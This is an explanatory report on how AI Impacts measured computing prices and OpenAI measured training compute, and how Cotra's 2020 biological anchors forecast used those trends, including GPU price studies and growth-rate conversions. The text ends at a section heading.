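# Early measurements of AI hardware prices and training compute, and their use in the 2020 biological anchors forecast

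## What was measured, and why forecasters wanted it

Between 2015 and early 2020, two small measurement efforts supplied most of the public figures on the computing that goes into AI. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, compiled records of how much computing a dollar buys. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI estimated how much computing researchers had used to train well-known AI systems since 2012. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used both kinds of figures in a draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*. The report forecast when it would become affordable to train an AI system that could transform the world economy.

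The two groups were in contact. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) thanks Grace for help with the post, and a day later AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) recorded the result, adding that AI Impacts had not checked the calculations. AI Impacts worked from price lists and chip specifications, while OpenAI relied mostly on experimental details reported in research papers.

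### Speeds, quantities and prices

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and is a unit for the amount of computation. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is a unit of speed. AI Impacts writes it as FLOPS, which is easy to misread as the plural of FLOP. A gigaFLOPS (GFLOPS) is 10^9 operations per second. The difference between speed and amount is important in forecasts that start from the brain. Cotra's central estimate is that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP/s. At that speed, it would perform about 10^24 FLOP over 32 years (about 10^9 seconds).

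Training compute is the total number of operations in the final training run of one model. OpenAI chose this quantity over the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the largest data centre because it expected compute per model to track the capabilities of the best models most closely. It reported the totals in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

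There are also two price measures. Price-performance is speed per dollar of purchase price, in FLOP/s per dollar. AI Impacts mostly tracked this using peak performance, the speed a chip would reach if all its arithmetic units were always busy, as calculated from its specifications. FLOP per dollar is the total number of operations a dollar buys. Calculating it from price-performance requires assuming how long the hardware lasts and what share of its peak speed a real training run achieves (its utilization).

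A figure from AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* (2017) shows the conversion. In November 2017 the cheapest graphics processors (GPUs), the kind of chip on which researchers train most neural networks, cost about $0.03 per GFLOPS. Three years is 9.5 × 10^7 seconds, so $0.03 buys at most 9.5 × 10^16 operations over that time, and a dollar buys about 3 × 10^18. If the training run achieves a third of peak speed, which is what OpenAI usually assumed for GPUs, the figure drops to 10^18. (AI Impacts did a similar calculation per hour of use, but its printed results are ten times too low: $0.03 spread over 26,280 hours is $1.1 × 10^-6 per GFLOPS-hour, not $1.1 × 10^-7.)

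Even 10^18 is too high, because it leaves out electricity, the rest of the machine and any time the chip is idle. In *Transformative AI and Compute*, Lennart Heim suggests using cloud rental prices as a proxy because they include such costs, along with the provider's profit.

### Why the trends mattered

Since at least the 1990s, forecasters had used hardware prices to predict when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra described the method to Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, and associated it with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil. The forecaster estimates the human brain's computing speed, extrapolates the falling price of computing, and expects human-level AI around the time a machine as fast as the brain becomes cheap, say $1,000 or $10,000. According to Cotra, the predicted dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030.

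The predicted date for cheap brain-speed hardware depends heavily on the slope of the price trend. At the 2017 price of $0.03 per GFLOPS, hardware that matched Cotra's 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, at least on paper, cost $30,000. Its price had to fall thirtyfold to reach $1,000. If performance per dollar grows tenfold every 4 years, which was AI Impacts' estimate for the preceding quarter century, that takes about 6 years. If it grows tenfold every 12 years, closer to what AI Impacts found for recent GPUs, it takes nearly 18. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* (2017) explains that it looked at recent prices because people used the long-run trend to predict when hardware for an AI mind might become cheap, and a departure from that trend was one of the main ways their predictions could fail.

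Cotra thought the older method had a more basic gap. A computer fast enough to run something like a human brain is no use without the program, and finding the program also takes computation. In machine learning, that search is the training run, which has to process a very large amount of data before the model is any good. Forecasters therefore need the price of a total amount of computation rather than the price of a given computing speed. They also need to estimate how much anyone would spend on a single run, which older forecasts could mostly leave out.

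OpenAI gave a more practical reason for measuring training compute. In its post, it named better algorithms, data and compute as the three drivers of AI progress. The first two are hard to track, but compute can be measured by counting operations. OpenAI also argued that more compute seems to lead predictably to better performance, at least in many existing domains. It added that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it urgent to address safety and malicious uses.

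Open Philanthropy's spending depended partly on when transformative AI was likely to arrive. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky had written in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and Cotra's project was partly a test of whether that view held up. If it did, Cotra told Filan, the organisation would put more into AI risk relative to other causes. It could also make more specific bets, such as on which institutions would build the systems and what the systems would look like. If there had been no plausible way for the technology to arrive within 30 years, slower work such as programmes for high-school students would have become more attractive.

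### Converting growth rates

Studies of hardware prices usually report the time in which performance per dollar grows tenfold. Studies of training compute tend to report a doubling time or a yearly multiple. Since 2 is 10 to the power 0.301, the doubling time is 0.301 times the tenfold time:

12 years × 0.301 = 3.6 years.

Dividing one by the doubling time in years gives doublings per year, the most convenient form for combining trends. The table converts five figures to this form: AI Impacts' recent GPU trend, its quarter-century trend, the two-year version of Moore's law that OpenAI used for comparison, the growth in compute for notable models since 2010 according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and OpenAI's result for the largest training runs of 2012 to 2018.

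| Growth as reported | Doubling time | Doublings per year | Multiple after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold in 12 years | 3.6 years | 0.28 | 1.21 |
| Tenfold in 4 years | 1.2 years | 0.83 | 1.78 |
| Doubling in 2 years | 2 years | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 4.1-fold each year | 5.9 months | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Doubling in 3.4 months | 3.4 months | 3.5 | 11.5 |

A fall in price and a rise in performance per dollar are the same change expressed as different percentages. If performance per dollar grows tenfold in four years, it rises by 78% a year, and the price of a given level of performance falls by 44% a year.

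### Compute, spending and price

One identity connects the two sets of measurements:

training compute = money spent on the run × FLOP per dollar.

Training compute is the product of the two factors on the right, so its growth rate in doublings per year is the sum of theirs. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million on a training run and gets 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a round number that allows for the costs left out above. The run uses 10^23 FLOP, or about 1,160 petaflop/s-days. If spending then doubles every year and FLOP per dollar grows tenfold in 12 years, training compute grows by 1.28 doublings a year, 1 from spending and 0.28 from hardware, and so doubles every 9.4 months. After three years the laboratory spends $8 million on a run, each dollar buys 1.78 times as much compute, and the run is 14 times larger, at 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

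To combine doubling times, one has to convert them to rates, add the rates, and convert the sum back to a time. In the example, the doubling times are 12 months for spending and 43 months for hardware, and the combined doubling time is shorter than either.

Laboratories seldom published what a training run cost, but the same identity can be used to estimate how fast spending grew. OpenAI had estimated how fast compute was growing and AI Impacts how fast hardware prices were falling, and subtracting the second rate from the first gives the growth in spending. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, set out to combine the two estimates in this way and asked how soon the largest experiments would become unaffordable. OpenAI had already attributed the growth in compute partly to better chips but primarily to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to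 pay for them, though it had not quantified this.

"Money spent" must mean the cost of using the hardware during the run. OpenAI believed that the largest runs of 2018 used hardware bought for single-digit millions of dollars, and noted that each run's share of that cost was much lower because the owner reuses the chips. An analyst who puts the purchase price into the identity instead needs a third factor for the run's length. Without it, a laboratory that trains for twice as long on the same machines would appear to get the extra compute for free.

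### The biological anchors model

Cotra's report estimates when someone will be able and willing to pay for the compute to train a transformative model. A transformative model is one with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra defines this more precisely as a tenfold speed-up in economic growth, with the world economy doubling in two and a half years instead of the current 25 or so. To estimate the year, Cotra compares the compute that training would require with the compute that a buyer's budget would cover.

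The requirement is a probability distribution over the training compute that such a model would need with 2020 algorithms. Cotra built it from six hypotheses, called biological anchors, that relate the compute needed to quantities from biology. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, the lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, and has a median of about 10^28 FLOP after an upward adjustment because engineered systems tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. The evolution anchor is based on the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons and has a median near 10^41 FLOP. Three neural network anchors and one based on the size of the human genome fall in between.

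On the budget side are three trends: the price of computing, the willingness to spend on a single run, and algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Heim describes all three as curves that grow at a steady exponential rate and later level off. They multiply, so for a year *Y* the model computes

the probability that (2020 requirement ÷ algorithmic improvement by *Y*) is no larger than (spending in *Y* × FLOP per dollar in *Y*).

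Measurements like those of AI Impacts and OpenAI go into the right-hand side, which is the identity from above. The evidence for algorithmic progress came from other work, mainly a study in which Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained image classifiers from different years to the same accuracy.

Most of the uncertainty is in the compute requirement. Cotra told Filan that its distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude. The growth rates of hardware and spending still matter because they determine how many years each order of magnitude adds to the forecast. If compute grows by 1.28 doublings a year, as in the example, a requirement ten times larger delays the date by 2.6 years. At half that growth rate the delay is 5.2 years, and over ten orders of magnitude the difference between the two rates comes to 26 years.

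### Order of publication

AI Impacts published its long-run price page, *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), on 10 March 2015. The page compares four earlier efforts to chart the price of computing. AI Impacts kept revising it until 2022, so the current version also contains some later figures. The wiki version of the first GPU price study, AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017), is dated 11 November 2017.

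OpenAI posted "AI and compute" on 16 May 2018, giving the doubling time as 3.5 months. It later changed the figure to 3.4, so both appear in the literature. AI Impacts published Carey's reply on its site on 10 July 2018. That December Ben Garfinkel, like Carey a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew the more pessimistic lesson that if recent progress had taken that much extra compute, then a given increase in compute was producing less progress than people had thought. In 2019 OpenAI added estimates for older systems, going back to the perceptron of 1959.

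AI Impacts published the second GPU price study, *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), on 25 March 2020, with Asya Bergal as primary author. Cotra wrote most of the biological anchors report before July 2020 and shared the draft in September. In the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra warned that the numbers were still changing, that many of the inputs were still uncertain, and that most of the effort so far had gone into the model's structure.

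## Historical records of computing power per dollar

AI Impacts' long-run page draws on four existing records of computing prices. AI Impacts reports that computing power per dollar grew tenfold every four years over the preceding quarter century. It gives slower rates for the whole period since the 1940s, with tenfold growth about every 5 years when speed is measured in instructions per second and about every 7.7 years when it is measured in floating-point operations per second.

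### The four series

In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), the economist William Nordhaus compiled prices and speeds for 107 devices, starting with hand arithmetic. According to AI Impacts, he measured speed in millions of standard operations per second, where a standard operation is a weighted mix of additions and multiplications. Performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, grew 55% a year from 1940 to 2001.

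Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used hardware trends in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Whole Brain Emulation* roadmap (2008) to estimate when computers could run a detailed simulation of a human brain. They took most of their data from John McCallum's list of processor prices and speeds. One of their fits uses MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and another uses floating-point speed on LINPACK, a benchmark that times a computer solving a large set of linear equations.

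The third series began as a 2006 dataset by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, who recorded MIPS per inflation-adjusted dollar for machines from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014) extended it to 2014 in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, using figures from hardware websites.

Wikipedia's list gives the price of hardware that could in theory reach one gigaFLOPS. For years when no single machine was that fast, it uses the combined cost of enough machines to reach that speed. AI Impacts found the list dubious. Many entries lacked citations, and AI Impacts could not substantiate the 2015 price in half an hour of searching. That price was less than a tenth of the lowest price AI Impacts had found itself.

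| Series | Speed measure | Years covered | Time to grow tenfold, whole period | Time to grow tenfold, latest stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Standard operations | 1940–2001 | 5 years | 4 years (1980s and 1990s) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS | 1940s to about 2002 | 5.6 years | 3.5 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOP/s on LINPACK | 1940s to about 2002 | 7.7 years | no estimate |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | 1940–2014 | 5.2 years | 4 years (2000–2014) |
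| Wikipedia | Theoretical FLOP/s | 1961–2015 | 3.9 years | 3.2 years (from 1997) |

The table leaves out the years before 1940, when growth was slow. For those years, Muehlhauser and Rieber's series shows a tenfold gain about every 20 years, and Nordhaus's shows a slight decline.

### Four, five or eight years

The four-year and five-year rates differ mainly because they cover different periods. In Muehlhauser and Rieber's data, MIPS per dollar grew by 14.2 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from 1940 to 2014, or one every 5.2 years. From 2000 to 2014, it grew by 3.5 orders of magnitude, or one every 4 years.

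The long-run average is slower because it includes a period of slower growth in the middle. Nordhaus expanded the sample to 253 devices in the published version of his study, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), and estimated a growth rate for each decade. A tenfold increase in computing power per dollar would take 5.1 years at the 1945–55 rate, 10.7 years at the 1975–85 rate and 3.1 years at the 1985–95 rate. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown, but Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that it might reflect the spread of cheap home computers with weaker processors.

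A constant growth rate is a rough summary of the historical data. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested whether the growth rate in Koh and Magee's data was constant, using only machines that set a new record. They rejected steady exponential growth in favour of growth that sped up over time, but could not tell whether it had sped up smoothly or switched once from a slower rate to a faster one.

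The headline figure of four years comes from the most recent part of each series. AI Impacts put the figures for all four series between 3.5 and 4 years, although Wikipedia's fits only when averaged over 54 years. The recent parts also cover different dates. Nordhaus's ends in 2001, while the 14-year part of Muehlhauser and Rieber's data starts in 2000. Only Muehlhauser and Rieber's data and Wikipedia's continue past 2002, so only these two series support the four-year rate for the later half of the quarter century.

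AI Impacts (2017) cites the eight-year figure in its page on recent prices, as "eight years (75 year trend)", without naming a series. The figure is almost certainly Sandberg and Bostrom's 7.7 years, rounded. AI Impacts had two long-run estimates for floating-point speed, one from Sandberg and Bostrom and one from Wikipedia, and it relied on the first because Wikipedia had only two entries from before 1990. The five-year and eight-year rates both cover the period since the 1940s, so the gap between them is mostly due to the difference between MIPS and LINPACK.

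Over 75 years, tenfold growth every 5 years makes 15 orders of magnitude, while tenfold growth every 7.7 years makes fewer than 10. Sandberg and Bostrom's comparison of the two measures accounts for only part of this difference. They found that a machine's floating-point speed rises roughly as its MIPS to the power 0.89. Dividing their 5.6-year estimate for MIPS by 0.89 gives 6.3 years for floating-point speed, just below the 95% confidence interval of 6.5 to 9.2 years around their LINPACK estimate. When they repeated the comparison in five-year windows between 1970 and 2000, the more reliable exponents were all close to 1, which would mean that the two speeds grew at nearly the same pace.

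In their own forecast, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 6.4 years for ordinary computers, not 7.7. The 6.4-year figure follows from the MIPS trend and an exponent of 0.88. The eight-year figure is the weakest of the three because it comes from one noisy fit and the data behind this "75 year trend" stop around 2002.

### Shared data

Nordhaus's rate agrees closely with Muehlhauser and Rieber's, but the two series share a source. Much of Nordhaus's data and most of Koh and Magee's came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compiled figures on 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published another well-known chart of computing per dollar, and its source list, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, also includes Moravec's data file and an earlier book of his.

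AI Impacts considered the other two series more independent, though it suspected some overlap there too. Sandberg and Bostrom's data did not appear to draw directly on Moravec. However, in a revision of his paper, Nordhaus (2002) took figures for the newest computers from McCallum's list, which Sandberg and Bostrom also used. From then on, Nordhaus's series overlapped with both of the other academic ones.

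Nordhaus found Moravec's data poorly documented and in places wrong, and set out to verify them against original sources. By July 2001 he had checked most of the performance estimates for machines since 1940. The 2002 revision, with 187 devices, put growth in computing power per dollar since 1940 at close to 50% a year instead of 55%, which lengthens the time for a tenfold increase from 5.3 to 5.7 years. The long-run rate therefore changed little after a fairly thorough check. AI Impacts nonetheless listed checking Moravec's data as future work, and Nordhaus's corrections would not have carried over to the other datasets automatically.

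### Errors of a factor of ten

AI Impacts explained that figures off by an order of magnitude are still useful for estimating a long-run trend that spans many orders of magnitude, but that judging the last five years takes much better data. If the final price in Muehlhauser and Rieber's series were wrong by a factor of ten, the total gain since 1940 would be 13.2 or 15.2 orders of magnitude instead of 14.2, and the time per tenfold gain would be 5.6 or 4.9 years instead of 5.2.

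Over five years, a tenfold error in the last price would greatly distort the estimated trend. If computing power per dollar grows by one order of magnitude every four years, the true gain over this period is 1.25 orders of magnitude. With the error, an analyst would measure 0.25 or 2.25, and would conclude that a tenfold gain takes 20 years or 2.2 years.

Such errors are realistic. If the true price of a gigaFLOPS in 2015 was ten times Wikipedia's figure, the time for the price to fall tenfold, measured since 1997, rises from 3.2 to 3.8 years, in line with the other series. Measured over the full 54 years, it rises only from 3.9 to 4.2 years. Muehlhauser and Rieber's data seem to fall sharply in the last few years, but a decline that short could easily be an error.

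Estimates of growth also depend on the choice of benchmark. Nordhaus compared two sets of test results for the same 30 personal computers over 11 months. Performance per dollar grew 24% a year on one benchmark and 38% on the other, and the benchmarks' publishers could not explain the difference.

AI Impacts noticed that the price axis on Nordhaus's chart seemed to differ from other sources by about seven orders of magnitude. An error that changes every machine's price by the same factor would not affect the growth rate, but any price read from the chart for a given year would be wrong.

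### Dating brain-scale hardware

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, which appears to process about ten one-million-point images per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per point to detect edges or motion, so matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 million MIPS. Moravec thought such a machine would make economic sense only at about $1,000, and expected it to reach that price in the 2020s.

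By Moravec's account, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in 1990. A brain-scale machine at that price therefore required a further gain of eight orders of magnitude. It would arrive in 2022 if each order of magnitude took four years, in 2030 if each took five, and in 2054 if each took eight.

Sandberg and Bostrom made the calculation for several levels of biological detail and a budget of $1 million. A simulation of individual neurons and their firing would need about 10^18 FLOP/s, which they expected by 2042 using data on ordinary computers, or by 2019 using data on supercomputers. A simulation that also tracked the chemistry inside the cells would need 10^25 FLOP/s, which they expected by 2087 or 2044, respectively. The earlier dates assume tenfold growth every 3.7 years, based on the speeds of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Those machines were gaining speed partly because each contained more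 processors. The list had no prices, and Sandberg and Bostrom based the starting price on the cost of a single machine.

Grace (2015) applied the four-year rate to these estimates. Running a brain at Moravec's estimate would already have cost about $3 an hour. The 10^18 FLOP/s simulation would have cost about $100,000 an hour, and its cost would fall a thousandfold by 2027, making it competitive with a person paid $100 an hour. A 10^25 FLOP/s simulation would reach the same cost in 2055. At the eight-year rate, the two dates would be 2039 and 2095.

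Grace thought a rough conversion between MIPS and FLOP/s was precise enough, since a tenfold error moved the date by only about four years. Sandberg and Bostrom had made a similar point about their estimates of the brain. This argument is reasonable for errors in the brain estimate or in today's price. An error in the growth rate is more serious because it changes the time needed for every remaining order of magnitude, and the published rates differed by a factor of two.

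### Mixed machines and measures

The series also combine very different machines. Muehlhauser and Rieber seem to have used only CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, while Wikipedia's list switches to GPUs for later years. Nordhaus estimated that an IBM supercomputer sold in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance as a Dell personal computer. A series that changes its mix of machines can therefore jump by more than a factor of ten without any change in technology.

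Nordhaus also had to join several measures of speed, because no single test covers both an adding machine and a modern computer. His index first uses the time needed for an addition, then formulas that include memory and word length, and finally benchmark programs. To check the joins, he had a colleague time 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a Dell computer. In that test, the computer was 4.7 × 10^11 times as fast as a person calculating by hand. The index gave 4.1 × 10^11, so over the whole period the joins had introduced little error for simple arithmetic.

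MIPS is a worse guide than LINPACK to how fast a computer can train neural networks, but Sandberg and Bostrom had fewer LINPACK results to draw on. MIPS counts a division the same as an addition and doesn't depend on the length of the numbers. Nordhaus likened it to judging an engine by its revolutions per minute. From the 1980s, manufacturers' MIPS ratings usually compared a computer's score on Dhrystone, a short test of integer operations, with that of an older machine, the VAX 11-780. Training a neural network consists mostly of floating-point multiplications and additions, many done in parallel on a GPU, and LINPACK comes closer to that work. The number of floating-point operations per instruction also varied by at least a factor of 100 between machines, so a MIPS rating is a poor predictor of how fast a computer would train a network.

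AI Impacts suggested treating desktop processors, supercomputers and GPUs separately. When it examined GPUs alone in 2017, it found much slower growth in computing power per dollar. Grace (2017) reported that the new prices were often much lower than expected from past trends, and sometimes higher, possibly because the performance measures differed.

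## GPU price studies and the evidence of a slowdown

AI Impacts studied GPU prices in 2017 and 2020, and both times found that computing was getting cheaper much more slowly than the long-run records suggested. For single-precision arithmetic, which stores each number in 32 bits, performance per dollar took 10 to 16 years to grow tenfold in the 2017 study and about 17 years in the 2020 study. Tenfold growth had taken 4 years over the preceding quarter century.

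Researchers with more data have since found faster growth, with performance per dollar doubling about every two to three years (tenfold in 7 to 10 years). That is still slower than tenfold every four years, which is equivalent to doubling every 1.2 years. Progress seems to have slowed, but by much less than the single-precision figures from AI Impacts suggested.

### The 2017 study

AI Impacts wanted one measure of speed for many kinds of hardware, preferably LINPACK, but could not find one. Some sources gave a figure in FLOPS without explaining where it came from. Twice, what looked like the same benchmark gave substantially different results at different times, apparently because someone had updated it.

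AI Impacts concentrated on GPUs because they were the cheapest hardware it could find. Top supercomputers cost about $3 per GFLOPS, compared with $0.03 for the best GPUs. A few popular CPUs cost $0.71 or more per GFLOPS as measured by Geekbench, a benchmark whose versions disagreed by up to a factor of five.

The first of AI Impacts' two datasets came from Wikipedia. It combined peak single-precision speeds with launch prices for GPUs made by Nvidia and AMD, the two leading producers, and for Intel's Xeon Phi processors. AI Impacts had checked only a few of the prices, and it left out many chips because it could not find their prices. It seems to have read the trend off the chart by eye. Performance per dollar had grown by between half an order of magnitude in eight years and a full order of magnitude in ten, which implies a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years, or a doubling every 3.0 to 4.8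 years.

The second dataset came from Passmark, a website that collects results from its own benchmark and ranks GPUs by performance per dollar. AI Impacts retrieved old copies of the ranking from the Internet Archive. Each copy lists the prices at the time it was archived, so an older GPU could appear near the top after its price had fallen. The highest scores were noisy because some disappeared from later copies, although a real improvement in 2012 should still have been on sale in 2013. AI Impacts therefore tracked the 95th percentile of the top 50, roughly the third-best GPU on the list. Performance per dollar at that rank doubled every 3.7 years, or grew tenfold every 12 years.

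The two datasets have different weaknesses, which makes their agreement more convincing. Wikipedia lists theoretical speeds and launch prices, while Passmark measures performance and records later prices. But both cover only GPUs and similar processors over roughly the same years, so they could not show whether other hardware had slowed too.

AI Impacts also warned that its researchers had looked for mistakes when a calculation gave an unbelievable result, but were less likely to notice errors that led to believable ones. The remaining errors therefore probably biased the result towards what the researchers found believable, and AI Impacts knew of no good remedy. This bias would have hidden part of the slowdown if the researchers expected the old four-year rate, but it is more worrying if they already suspected that progress had slowed. Grace presented the finding as tentative and wrote that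 "this cursed investigation" might still contain undiscovered errors.

### The 2020 study

Asya Bergal's study for AI Impacts distinguished release prices from active prices. The release price is what the manufacturer suggests at launch, and the active price is what the GPU sells for later, often through resellers. Active prices should be closer to what buyers pay, since many popular GPUs are older models that have become cheaper.

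Bergal gathered release prices by looking through Wikipedia's lists of GPUs and searching for popular models, then converted them to 2019 dollars. The lowest release price per GFLOPS fell by about 17% a year from late 2007 to January 2020, or tenfold in 12.5 years. It stopped falling in 2017, when it reached the $0.03 that AI Impacts had already reported. AI Impacts offered $20 to anyone in a Facebook group of about 750 people who could find a cheaper GPU missing from the dataset, and after two months nobody had claimed the money. Prices had also stalled from early 2009 to 2011, so Bergal did not take the new stall as evidence of a lasting slowdown.

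For active prices, Bergal collected 38,138 price points for 352 GPUs from Passmark, covering 2011 to early 2020. Passmark appeared to take its prices from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. Peak speeds came from TechPowerUp, an online database of chip specifications. Several times, a GPU was briefly listed at a very low price, and spot checks suggested that sellers had only one or a few of them. Such bargains don't affect AI progress, so Bergal removed the cheapest 5% of the data in every 10-day period. The trend line runs through the lowest remaining price in each period. For half precision, which had fewer data, the periods were 30 days long.

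Bergal also tracked half-precision fused multiply-adds, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. Half precision uses 16 bits per number, which is enough for much of deep learning. Neural networks need enormous numbers of these operations. In 2017 Nvidia began to include Tensor Cores, units that only perform multiply-adds and can each do 64 per clock cycle.

| Type of operation | Tenfold time, release prices | Tenfold time, active prices (95% interval) | Doubling time, active prices (95% interval) |
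|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 12.5 years | 17 years (16.3–18.1) | 5.1 years (4.9–5.4) |
| Half precision | 8 years | 10 years (8.8–11) | 3.0 years (2.6–3.3) |
| Half-precision fused multiply-add | 4 years | 4.5 years (4–5.2) | 1.4 years (1.2–1.6) |

AI Impacts rounded the 4.5 years up to 5 in its summary, which makes the doubling time 1.5 years. The half-precision series are also shorter than the single-precision ones, with active prices starting in 2015 instead of 2011.

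The intervals come from bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the data and refitting the trend to each. This measures how much the result depends on which prices happen to be in the dataset, but not whether the dataset is reliable. Bergal had a second dataset of 319,147 prices from price-comparison sites, hosted on the data-sharing site Kaggle. It gave 12 years for single precision on its own and 16 when combined with Passmark's data. Both figures are outside the interval of 16.3 to 18.1 years. Bergal had good reason to distrust the Kaggle data, which included a GPU on sale in 2014 that only came out in 2016, but the real uncertainty is still wider than the interval.

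The gap between 12.5 years for release prices and 17 for active prices is partly due to different starting dates, since release prices from 2011 onwards give 13.5 years. AI Impacts did not fully explain the rest, but one of its spot checks suggests that active prices started lower. In early 2011 the cheapest active price per GFLOPS was about a quarter below the cheapest release price, because the AMD Radeon HD 5850 had dropped from $259 at launch to $185. If both series reached the same price by 2020, the lower starting point alone would lengthen the figure from 13.5 years to about 17.

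Cryptocurrency mining also pushed up GPU prices in 2017. AnandTech, a hardware news site, called this the biggest boom and bust that mining had yet caused in the GPU market, with the peak at the start of 2018. Mining made little difference to the single-precision trend. With data only up to the end of 2016, the trend implied a tenfold fall in price every 16 years instead of every 17. For half precision, the published figures contradict each other. AI Impacts reported that prices fell 14% a year in 2015 and 2016, and that this would give a tenfold fall in about 8 years. A tenfold fall would take about 15 years at that rate, and would require a fall of about 25% a year to happen in 8. In either case, two years of prices are too few to establish a trend.

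A straight line fitted the single-precision prices about as well as an exponential curve. Bergal chose the exponential because computing prices had fallen that way in the past. The choice matters little within the nine years of data but a great deal in a forecast, because a price that falls along a straight line eventually reaches zero.

### Comparison with the long-run trend

The 2017 page reported growth that was slower than the long-run rate but showed no sign of slowing further between 2011 and 2017. If GPUs had once followed the four-year rate, the change must have come before 2011, or before 2008 judging by Bergal's release prices.

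That is hard to reconcile with the longer records. In Muehlhauser and Rieber's data, MIPS per dollar grew by 3.5 orders of magnitude between 2000 and 2014, a period that overlaps with the GPU studies by several years. If growth had dropped to the GPU rate of tenfold in 12 years at the start of 2008, the last six years would account for only half an order of magnitude, leaving three for the first eight. Computing power per dollar would then have had to grow tenfold every 2.7 years from 2000 to 2008, faster than in any decade Nordhaus measured. More likely, MIPS per dollar and GPU speed per dollar were growing at different rates in the same years, or the last few prices in the older series are wrong, as AI Impacts suspected.

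Grace thought the slowdown probably did not come from using different measures. The overlap between the series counts against Grace's view. At least part of the difference between 4 years and 12 must come from comparing different machines and different measures of speed.

A trend for GPUs alone also leaves out the gain from switching to them from CPUs. In AI Impacts' 2017 figures, the cheapest CPU it checked cost about 24 times as much per GFLOPS as the best GPU. This overstates the GPU's advantage, because the GPU's speed was theoretical and the CPU's was measured. But if the real advantage was close to 24-fold, a buyer who switched gained as much as five or six years of progress at the old rate would have brought. Grace raised a similar possibility, that growth had been faster for a period somewhere in between and the data did not show it.

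### Larger samples of GPUs

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organisation, estimated faster improvement. It analysed 223 Nvidia and AMD GPUs and found that single-precision performance per dollar doubled every 1.5 years. The points did not lie on a straight line even on a logarithmic scale, and the Median Group gave more weight to the chips with the best performance per dollar, so newer chips strongly influenced the result. Together with AI Impacts' figures, this gave forecasters doubling times from 1.5 to 5.1 years for nominally the same quantity.

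In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found errors in the Median Group's estimates, which the Median Group then corrected. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu combined the Median Group's data with a larger academic dataset, removed duplicates, and dropped GPUs from before 2006, when GPUs were not yet suitable for general computing and most data sheets gave no theoretical speed. This left 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Their single-precision performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72), which is equivalent to a tenfold increase every 8.2 years.

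This is about half of Bergal's doubling time of 5.1 years. (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu list Bergal's single-precision result as 4.4 years, or a tenfold improvement in 14.7 years, which is close to the midpoint between the release-price and active-price figures.) Much of the difference arises because Bergal followed the cheapest hardware available at each moment, while Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted a line through all GPUs. When they kept only the GPU with the best performance per dollar in each month, 57 in all, the doubling time rose to 2.95 years.

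The 470 GPUs also have only one price each, so the dataset does not track how a chip gets cheaper over time. The closer comparison is therefore with Bergal's release prices, which give a doubling time of 3.8 years. The remaining difference, between 2.95 and 3.8 years, may come mostly from the periods the data cover. Bergal's data end in January 2020, about three years into a stall in release prices, and a flat stretch at the end of a series lowers the slope of the whole trend line. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had nearly two more years of data.

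The better approach depends on the purpose. Bergal's minimum price approximates what a laboratory pays if it looks for the cheapest computation and can buy enough chips at that price. Bergal did not know how Passmark's retail prices compared with bulk prices. A line fitted to all GPUs describes the whole market, including many models that no AI researcher would buy.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu therefore also looked at 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train well-known machine learning models. The doubling time for these was 2.07 years. With so few chips, the interval is wide, 1.54 to 3.13 years, and the result does not differ significantly from the one for all GPUs. They suggested that laboratories may have started buying better GPUs, since the older chips in the group were middling value for their time and the newer ones were among the best. This shift can make the trend steeper even if the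 hardware improves no faster. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu concluded that a doubling time of 2.5 years best described the preceding 15 years, and considered anything below 2 or above 3 implausible.

They also checked whether leaving out GPUs without a known price had distorted the sample. They had speeds for 1,848 GPUs, most of them without prices, and speed grew at almost the same rate in this group as in the smaller group with known prices.

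### Chip area and precision

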